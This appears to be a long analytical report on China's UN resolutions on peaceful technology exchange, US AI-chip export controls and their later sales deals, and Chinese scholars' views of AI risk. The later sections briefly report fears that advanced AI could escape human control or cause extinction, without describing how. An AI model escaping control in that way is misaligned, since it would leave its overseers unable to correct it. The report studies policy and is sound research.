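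The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all recognise a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2024), notes that none of them obliges a member to supply any particular technology, and all attach conditions that the importer must first meet. Governments have argued for decades about how much the right is worth, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that India helped found, has long complained that trade restrictions make it hollow.

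In 2021 China put this complaint into a draft resolution. Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the Assembly's committee on disarmament narrowly approved it in November, with the United States among 55 countries voting against. The timing helped China because the United States and Britain had just agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. An observer quoted by Huang called the deal "a typical non-peaceful military exchange". Beijing could ask why a close ally would get naval reactors while developing countries had trouble buying civilian equipment.

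The full UN General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December as *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persisted, and held that nonproliferation arrangements should be open to all states. It urged governments not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". This request applies "without prejudice" to nonproliferation obligations, and a government that believes its controls are lawful can vote for it and change nothing. Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

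The 2021 resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting 78-page United Nations report included submissions from the United States, Britain and the European Union, so the main opponents argued their side within the process China had started. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, described that process in China Daily as an open dialogue on peaceful uses and export control under the United Nations. A large part of the resolution's purpose was to move the discussion from the supplier groups, which make their rules in private and by invitation, to a body where every state has a vote.

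In December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted a second text, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022). In 2021 the Assembly had recognised the right to exchange technology "in accordance with relevant international obligations", but the 2022 text recognised the right without those words. It also declared that all countries are entitled to benefit from science and technology. These changes made the right slightly broader and its conditions slightly less prominent, although the Assembly repeated that nobody should abuse it for proliferation.

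The third text, adopted on 2 December 2024, was harsher about exporters. According to SIPRI, the Assembly now described undue restrictions as "increasing", included among them unilateral coercive measures that violate international law, and said that states were using nonproliferation arrangements to impose such restrictions. It was more moderate about the supplier groups, no longer holding that they should be open to all states and asking only that they be inclusive "in line with their respective mandates". It was strange for China to have sponsored the older wording while it was keeping India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

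The Assembly adopted a fourth text in December 2026. By then China had listed the resolution among the priorities of its Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme for international security. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs was also promising to build a "non-discriminatory non-proliferation and export control order".

### Who voted for them

The UN General Assembly adopted the 2021 resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The other 30 of its 193 members did not vote. The yes vote rose to 94 in 2022 and to 105 in 2024, according to SIPRI. After the 2026 vote, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of another high total but gave no figure in its published remarks.

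Opposition came mainly from the United States and its allies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors of the first resolution, including China. The sponsors included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which were all under American sanctions in 2021, as well as Pakistan, Ethiopia, Algeria and Cambodia. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were not on the list.

Support among developing countries was far from complete. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members. Even if every yes vote came from the group, at least 56 of its members abstained, voted no or did not vote in 2021, and at least 29 did so in 2024. A majority of developing countries supported the resolution by 2024, but Chinese diplomats still overstate that support when they call the resolution the common demand of the developing world.

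China gained support between 2022 and 2024. Fifteen countries switched to voting yes. Seven of them had abstained before (Brazil, Colombia, Botswana, Madagascar, Maldives, Seychelles, and Saint Kitts and Nevis), six had not voted (including Zambia and Azerbaijan), and Liberia and Nauru had voted no. Four earlier supporters did not vote yes again, as Côte d'Ivoire abstained and the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea did not vote.

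Nauru's switch probably had little to do with export controls. The island broke relations with Taiwan and recognised Beijing in January 2024, and by November it was among the sponsors of China's draft in the United Nations committee. Brazil's vote in favour is better evidence of a policy grievance, because Brazil knew the suppliers' rules first-hand. It had just chaired both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, and as chair of the nuclear group it had spoken of balancing security against states' technological development. Argentina, which belongs to all the supplier groups, moved the other way, from abstaining to voting no.

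India and Mexico abstained on all three resolutions through 2024. India's abstention is the most informative, because its history of being denied technology is better documented than that of almost any country that voted yes. India still has reason to resent the suppliers, but it now belongs to three of their four groups and wants to join the fourth. It also has little desire to help China lead the developing world. A country can therefore sympathize with the complaint but abstain because it distrusts China, so an abstention does not show that it is content with export controls.

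In November 2024, delegates in committee voted separately on the paragraph complaining of export restrictions and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Those 87 votes are the clearest measure of support for the complaint itself, and they are well below the 105 that the whole resolution received a month later. Attendance may explain some of the difference, since the two votes took place in different bodies. But the resolution also praises development and technical cooperation, which attracts governments that would not otherwise condemn export controls.

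### The suppliers' replies

Western governments answered that the supplier groups benefit all countries, including non-members, because customs officers can use the common lists to know what to look for and exporters can sell more freely to buyers whose controls they trust. Some governments added that nobody had shown that export controls measurably affect economic development, and cited studies in which countries that adopt such controls also trade more in high technology.

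Those studies support less than the governments wanted. Countries that already trade in advanced goods have more reason to adopt controls, so the trade may come before the controls. Adopting controls also differs from being their target, so a finding that Malaysia trades more after adopting an export control law would not show what India lost when it could not buy rocket technology.

The argument about China's motives became blunter in 2024. Some delegations said more or less openly that Beijing had brought the resolution because of Western restrictions on China, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to use civilian advances for military purposes, was itself one of the main challenges to effective multilateral export controls. Both points have force, but they concern the sponsor and leave open whether Zambia or Brazil has a legitimate complaint. SIPRI, which is hardly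 hostile to the supplier groups and took part in EU-led events to explain them, concluded that China had drawn on wider grievances about national export controls and sanctions. It also found that sanctions often obstruct technology transfers more than export controls do, and that supply restrictions are only one obstacle among many.

SIPRI found few if any signs that votes for the resolutions had harmed the supplier groups' work, and China went on taking part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did far more damage, because Russia can block decisions in three of the four groups. Many governments that voted yes or abstained have adopted the suppliers' control lists for their own exports, often with Western training. Up to 2024, resentment of the rules had not stopped these governments from applying them, but SIPRI's researchers feared that it might if the dispute grew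 more heated and exporters took more measures on their own.

### From nuclear technology to AI

Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 resolution mentions AI or computer chips. Both refer throughout to "materials, equipment and technology", and the treaties they cite concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. None of the changes that SIPRI described in the 2024 text concerns AI either. The resolutions became linked to chips in the debate around them, because many governments took them as an attack on American controls on semiconductors and quantum computers. But the Assembly passed the first resolution ten months before the chip controls of October 2022, so that vote cannot have been a response to them.

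Chinese officials themselves linked the new resolution to AI in 2026. When the committee approved the text, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke of science and technology generally, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). After the final vote, her colleague Guo Jiakun said that AI was advancing fast while the technology gap between North and South widened, and that building a "technology iron curtain" through export controls had no popular support (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua, 2026). Guo gave AI as his reason for valuing the resolution, but he did not claim that the Assembly had condemned controls on AI, and the votes should not be read that way.

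The comparison with India's disputes is nonetheless fair in several respects. AI chips, like the Cray, are dual-use. The same machine can forecast rain or help design a weapon, and the seller cannot easily tell which the buyer will do. A few countries make the essential equipment and can agree among themselves whom to refuse. The January 2025 American rule that sorted countries into tiers resembles the Tarapur dispute. India's experience also gives governments a practical reason to worry about dependence, because in these disputes a supplier twice went back on an agreed sale to suit its own policy or an ally's.

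The legal part of the argument does not carry over to AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the peaceful use of science and technology an inalienable right of all states and cites the weapons treaties as its source. But those treaties cover particular fields, and in each of them states gave something up. A country that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can say that exporters owe it civilian nuclear technology in return. No treaty guarantees access to AI in exchange for restraint, and no government has renounced a class of AI models to get it. A developing country that cannot buy advanced chips may have been treated unfairly and may suffer economic harm, but nobody has broken a treaty promise to supply it with AI.

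India was in a similar legal position because it had never signed the nuclear treaty, but its complaint was still taken seriously. After refusing for thirty years to open its civilian reactors to inspectors under pressure alone, it agreed when suppliers offered fuel and technology in return. This suggests that an AI agreement would have to give a country reliable access to chips or models in exchange for letting outsiders check how it used them. China's resolutions call for access without requiring new inspections in return. Beijing has also begun to act as a supplier with secrets to protect. Its draft controls on AI exports appeared in October 2026, the same month the committee approved its fourth resolution against undue restrictions.

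## The American chip controls of October 2022 and their later bargaining

Russia can block decisions in the supplier group that covers dual-use electronics, and the United States acted alone when it announced controls on chips for AI on 7 October 2022. It promised to replace them if a supplier group adopted a common version, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

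### Chips, machines and people

The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both thresholds.

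Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to anyone in China, and the bureau would normally refuse to grant one. The requirement also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American software or technology, which matters because Taiwan makes most of the best chips. The bureau expected the controls as a whole to add about 1,700 licence applications a year.

A second group of restrictions covered chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), listed the thresholds. Exporters needed a licence to supply a factory in China that made processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. The bureau would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned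 factories and would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones.

The rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they were only servicing a foreign machine that American export law did not otherwise cover. Earlier law had applied mainly to Americans who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. The bureau now required a licence whether or not they knew this, arguing that "military-civil fusion" had made it too hard to tell which chips were for weapons. Within days, American equipment makers were withdrawing staff from Chinese plants.

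### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The rule restricted only chips that met both the processing and data-exchange thresholds, so Nvidia could get around it by designing chips that fell below one of them. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange test. According to the National Law Review, it kept the processing threshold and added a test of "performance density", which is processing power relative to chip size. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that the new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The bureau left some powerful gaming chips unrestricted.

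The 2023 revision also affected countries that nobody had accused of building weapons with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries, which included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Buyers there now had to apply for a licence, though most could expect approval unless their parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

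In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software that were newly controlled, and 140 organisations added to the American trade blacklist.

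### Weapons, surveillance and the lead

The bureau justified the 2022 rule mainly on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and track its citizens without regard for their rights. The most specific evidence concerned the Tianhe supercomputers, which the National University of Defense Technology had built with American parts and which the bureau believed China used in nuclear weapons work. That accusation dated from 2015, and the university had been on the blacklist since then. The rule named 28 blacklisted organisations, but the restriction on chips applied to every buyer in China, including hospitals and weather services.

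Three weeks before the rule appeared, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described its purpose differently. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had used a "sliding scale" in export controls and had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough, and that in advanced logic and memory chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken their forces over time.

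On the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the commentator Lamb (2022) discussed the speech alongside the new American security strategy, which he said reflected a Cold War mentality. The speech's line about the lead is the best single piece of evidence for the containment charge, because a senior official said it openly before the rule came out and set no limit on how large the lead should be.

American officials denied that the controls were meant to contain China. In April 2023 Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said the security measures were not designed to gain an economic advantage or to stifle China's modernisation. A week later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said they were not the "technology blockade" Beijing described. He said they covered a narrow slice of technology and did not target emerging economies. The last assurance became harder to defend that October, when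 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Vietnam.

The rules support both purposes. The military reasons are specific and, for dual-use chips, plausible. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also treated the American lead as a security interest in itself. In 2023 it cited a finding by Congress that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and manufacturing. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) went further, describing China's wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a continuing threat and listing damage to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies among the harms. A client note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, summarized the aims as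 delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

American officials saw no contradiction between seeking safety and seeking an advantage over China. If the danger is a stronger Chinese military, keeping China behind reduces that danger, so the two aims are nearly the same. The Chinese government can accept that description of the policy and still call it containment.

Frontier risk played a very small part in the justification for the chip controls. The reasons given in 2022 concerned what the Chinese state might deliberately do with computing power, not accidents or amateurs. In December 2024, when it justified the memory controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote that advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. AI developers give similar warnings, but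 a rule aimed at China is poorly suited to these risks because an amateur could be anywhere and could be using an American model.

The United States did not accept similar limits itself. In October 2023 Biden ordered American developers to report on their largest training runs and share safety test results, but he did not cap their computing power. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but left the chip controls in place.

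### Beijing's answer in Geneva and at the mine

The day after the announcement, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony and predicted that the policy would hurt and isolate the United States. She did not address the claims about nuclear weapons research.

On 12 December 2022 China filed a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization. It argued, among other things, that the controls broke the rules against restricting exports and against treating members unequally. The commerce ministry said Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far. Trade law contains an exception for "essential security interests", which covers goods destined for armed forces and action taken in war or other emergencies. The United States replied that the organisation should not judge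 a member's national security.

China had some reason to hope for a favourable ruling. Three days before it filed its complaint, a WTO panel had rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. But a ruling would probably have changed nothing, because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so a losing government could block a ruling indefinitely by appealing. By 2025 China had still not asked for a panel. The complaint mainly put China's objection on record, and it left open whether chips that train AI models count as military supplies.

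China's other responses had more effect. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. That summer it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and produced mainly in China. The day after the American announcement of December 2024, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. China justified these measures on national security grounds, the same reasoning it had condemned in the American rule.

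### A share of the revenue

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored about 2,400, half the original threshold. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could not sell elsewhere. Three months later the administration changed its mind. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in trade talks with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change by saying that China would get only the fourth-best American chip and that its developers would stay dependent on American technology.

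In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the American government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and called the H20 obsolete. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia said later that month that the government had issued no regulation to put it into force.

The two governments openly traded concessions on export controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Washington suspended for one year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

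Trump made the larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold and over six times the H20's score. Trump said the deal excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and described such chips as vital to modern military applications.

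In January 2026 the bureau turned the announcement into a rule. It would now consider licence applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested them and that sales to China were no more than half of sales to American customers. To collect its share, the government put a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

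Very few H200s followed. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that Washington had approved small amounts, but that the company had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied, and had discouraged domestic firms from buying American chips. Chinese customs officers later held up the H200. Beijing had complained for three years about being denied these products, but put self-reliance first when Washington offered some. It may also have doubted that the supply would last, which would be reasonable after the H20 had gone from legal to restricted and back within four months.

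In November 2026 Trump said that Blackwell chips might be sold to China once they were outdated. That same month his administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the new curbs would strain relations that had only just improved.

### Can a government sell what it calls dangerous?

Critics of the controls argue that the talk of danger was a pretext, because a government that believed a chip could help cause a catastrophe would not allow its sale in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The revenue share is the most damaging to the safety rationale, since the payment does nothing to make the chip safer in the buyer's hands.

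Defenders reply that the controls were always a matter of degree. Older chips train models more slowly and at greater cost. If the United States allows each generation to be sold to China only after moving on to a better one, China remains behind and American companies still earn money for research. On this view, the H200 became less sensitive when Blackwell replaced it, and Trump was only stating this principle in his November remark.

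The reply makes the sales consistent with a policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, but that is the "sliding scale" Sullivan declared out of date in September 2022. He also criticised the H200 decision, arguing that China's main problem was a shortage of computing power and that Trump was solving it. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule disagreed with the later administration that allowed the sales, so the 2025 sales are good evidence of what the controls meant to Trump but weak evidence of what those officials intended.

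The defence also works better for some dangers than for others. In a contest between armies, relative strength matters, so an old chip may be harmless if the other side has better ones. But the danger that a model helps an amateur make a pathogen depends on what that model can do, and a country with enough H200s can train the same model as one with Blackwell chips, only later and at higher cost. A delay could still improve safety if the leading country used it to prepare defences, but not if it used its lead to go faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that treating AI as a race encourages both sides to cut corners on safety and makes people more likely to lose control of the technology. They quote Trump's declaration of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and judge that China does not yet appear bent on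 racing to build machines far more intelligent than people.

The critics' inference goes too far, because governments often trade away protection against dangers they believe in. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did so when it exempted India from some of its export rules in 2008, although plutonium was still just as dangerous. The chip sales show that the Trump administration ranked the risk below revenue, rare earths and good relations with Xi, at least for chips one generation old, but they don't show whether the risk exists. They did make it harder for American officials to ask other countries to go without chips for the sake of safety, since those countries had seen Washington bargain over its own controls.

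### What the controls did in China

The controls made computing power scarce in China but did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and said the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. Supporters and opponents of the controls both cite this case. The H800 could be legally exported to China until late 2023, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the October 2022 rule. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, said in 2024 that its problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money.

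China also makes its own AI chips, but not nearly enough. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a domestically made 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the 14-nanometre level at which the rule was meant to stop Chinese chipmaking. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang has reason to stress the cost of the controls, but the fall left a large market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though nobody knows how large the gap would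 have been without the controls.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model software projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

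These figures show that the changes happened together, but not that the controls caused them. The increases are small, and both governments had favoured open-source AI before the controls tightened. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to give models away, since free models attract users whom a newcomer could not easily win otherwise. Still, Jin and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because a company that cannot count on foreign chips or services gains from models it can run and adapt on whatever hardware it has.

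If they are right, by making computing power scarce the controls may have had the side effect of encouraging America's main competitor to release open-weight models, the form that is hardest to control. This matters for frontier risk because the developer of a closed model can refuse a dangerous request or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

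## How Chinese scholars read Western talk of AI risk

The chip controls changed both what Chinese companies can buy and how Chinese scholars write about AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in April 2024 that pessimistic views of American AI leadership had become more common in China since the controls began. Her comments appeared in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, which she wrote with Rogier Creemers of Leiden University.

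A scholar who distrusts Washington may still think AI is dangerous. Some Chinese authors describe AI leadership and the AI rules that Western governments propose as instruments of American power. Others accept the dangers but object that Western governments and companies decide which dangers count. Several scientists and security specialists think AI could cause a catastrophe and want China to work with the United States to prevent one. Many other authors say little about catastrophe and worry about development, jobs and political stability. Some authors hold more than one of these views.

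### AI as an instrument of American hegemony

Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, made one of the fuller cases against the United States in an article for a Chinese international security journal. They wrote it after the release of ChatGPT, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated it as *A Reshaped World?*.

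Huang Rihan and Yao begin by arguing that AI research builds on itself. Training a large model takes data, computers and years of investment, so a country that starts early keeps extending its lead. That lead spreads to other industries, later arrivals follow the country's methods, and it ends up writing the rules. They expect the winner to take most of the benefits.

Chinese scholars think developing countries will lose the most from AI. These countries offer the world economy cheap labour and raw materials, but AI reduces the demand for labour, and many of them lack the infrastructure and skills to use it well. They can either learn from the leading countries, which deepens their dependence, or keep taking in the industries those countries no longer want. A country that cannot freely import chips will find it especially hard to catch up.

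Huang Rihan and Yao say Washington understands what AI can do for armies and industry and has therefore tied its lead in AI to preserving American hegemony. They cite as evidence a series of American "S&T wars" (science and technology wars) against China and Washington's technology alliances with Japan and South Korea. They also accuse the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, of using its "Hiroshima AI Process" to seize the leading voice on which values AI should follow. With this accusation, they come closest to calling Western talk of AI governance a cover for seeking power.

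The economic part of the argument is plausible, but AI could widen the gap between countries even if nobody in Washington intended it. The prediction about chips looks weaker now that Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. The scholars' remedy has the same fault as the policy they criticise, because it also seeks advantage for one country. They want China to share its models, train foreign specialists and lead a new organisation for AI research, partly to win friends among developing countries, and to pursue rule-making power and technological leadership for itself.

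Huang Rihan and Yao quote Elon Musk's warning of "great danger" without questioning his motives, and they do not say that the West invented the dangers. They add others of their own, including forged videos, leaked government data, easier cybercrime and mass unemployment.

Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law makes a more sweeping accusation in *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From the fantasy of monopoly to global sharing"), arguing that American elites want to keep for themselves the productive power that AI will create. Gao says that closing off the technology could bring on a general crisis of capitalism, beginning in the West, while China leads a new round of globalisation that breaks the blockade and helps developing countries. The argument draws on a Marxist theory that capitalism postpones its crises by expanding outwards, so readers who reject that theory have little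 reason to accept the prediction.

### Who decides which dangers count

In September 2025 China Daily published *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* by Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Dong was puzzled that scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI may threaten human survival, then go back to competing as soon as the conference ends. She asked why, if the threat is real, even survival can't unite people.

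She answers that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is the greatest. The blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon are plain facts, and climate change has measurable indicators, but people disagree over whether to fear unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something nobody has thought of from AI. This uncertainty lets each government and company promote the definition of AI risk that suits it.

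Dong says that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents its companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. In Dong's account, Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulating data, while OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise the safety problems they are best equipped to study. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, arguing that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

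Yet she thinks the dangers are real. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", she writes, and she considers safeguards essential however people define the risk. She wants countries to try different forms of regulation and learn from one another, because she thinks a single worldwide framework is neither achievable nor necessary.

Dong's argument is more careful than the usual accusation of containment because she examines everybody's interests, including China's. But her account of the American position was already out of date. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI developers eight months earlier, and by then the emphasis on existential risk was more typical of some American companies than of the American government. Her contrast with nuclear weapons also explains less than it seems to, because India disputed who should be allowed to have a nuclear bomb even though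 nobody doubted what one could do. Better measurements of AI risk might settle some arguments about the danger without settling the argument about unequal rules.

Her centre has tried to ease disputes over definitions by working on a glossary with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank with which it holds unofficial talks on AI. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and that each gave its own definition of nine of them. A shared glossary can show whether two experts who say "loss of control" mean the same thing, though it cannot remove a conflict of interest.

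Qi Haotian of Peking University explains why such differences matter in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), published in 2025. He classifies dealings between countries over AI by how large the risk is and how easily people can identify it. He argues that parties who judge the size of a risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. A government might therefore refuse a limit because it thinks the danger is small, even if it doesn't suspect the other side's motives.

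### Catastrophe as a reason to cooperate

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, blames the idea of an AI race for much of the mistrust. In *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), she argues that governments in a race put speed first and share less information about risks. They also come to see any gain for one side as a loss for the other, so that "even defensive or precautionary measures" look like strategic moves. For example, a suspicious American official could easily read China's draft export controls as retaliation for the chip rules rather than a precaution against misuse.

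Xiao thinks this mistrust is dangerous because people may be unable to tell an AI accident from an attack. A faulty system could disrupt a network, and the government that ran the network might blame a foreign enemy. AI acts so quickly that officials would have little time to find out what happened. She concludes that rivals need to cooperate on these risks even though they do not trust each other.

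She proposes small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate during AI incidents. As precedents, she cites the hotlines and arms control agreements that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War while they remained enemies.

Xiao's advice to separate the control of risks from the competition over capabilities is hard to follow, as she admits. An exchange about testing methods may reveal little about a country's capabilities. But computing power determines both how dangerous a model can become and how well a country competes, so a limit on it affects both. The small steps she proposes mostly avoid this problem.

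In September 2026, before planned talks between the two governments, Xiao made the case again in *Foreign Policy*. She wrote that the two countries were beginning to agree that AI safety matters, and noted that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of the Chinese company Z.ai had recently spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In a March 2026 CISS report, she and five co-authors had discussed how terrorists and criminals might misuse frontier models.

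Some Chinese scientists worried about advanced AI well before the chip controls. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang Tiejun wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass human intelligence. He was hopeful, but said it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They feared that such systems would be impossible to interpret, run on unreliable algorithms and hardware, and escape control.

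Huang Tiejun supported the 2023 pause letter but has not consistently advocated slowing down. In 2025 he said the right answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also called for as much investment in addressing risks as in development, although his own institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line that equal progress would make on a graph. His laboratory runs one of China's largest groups of AI safety researchers, which is better evidence of his concern for safety than the slogan. The laboratory's results are less impressive than its aims. Zhou presented one of its models, SafeWork-R1, as an example of building safety in from the start,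 but the model's training does not obviously differ from standard methods.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua accepts some Western warnings and has doubted others. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He has since said that machines more intelligent than people should face restrictions and that the world needs common standards.

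Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes furthest. He signed the pause letter and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 Global Times, the newspaper that later called the "China AI threat" a containment strategy, published his warning that AI might eventually replace humanity and cause its extinction. In late April 2026 he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, joined a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Its theme was that advanced AI poses risks no country can manage alone, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

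### Development and political stability first

Much Chinese writing on AI security concerns a different danger, the harm AI might do to the political system. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan of the China University of Mining and Technology examine this in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI affects political security and how to govern the risks"). They note that AI helps governments sort information, make decisions and learn how well their policies work. But as recommendation algorithms replace human editors in choosing what people read, they write, some users may drift from the official ideology and lose faith in the country's institutions. Countries may also clash over control of the internet.

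They propose that human editors and machines check content together, and that the state use AI to strengthen political security. In their view, a model is unsafe if it weakens the party's hold on public opinion, even if it could never help anyone make a pathogen. A Western warning about laboratory misuse might be true and still be a low priority for them.

Official policy has had similar priorities. In his part of *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers concludes from four Chinese documents that Beijing puts managing risk first, particularly threats to the regime from undesirable content or national security problems. He finds that Beijing also sees AI as critical to a new growth model. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT made China worry about falling behind and about the security of its ideology and regime. The government responded by regulating generative AI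 and developing its own.

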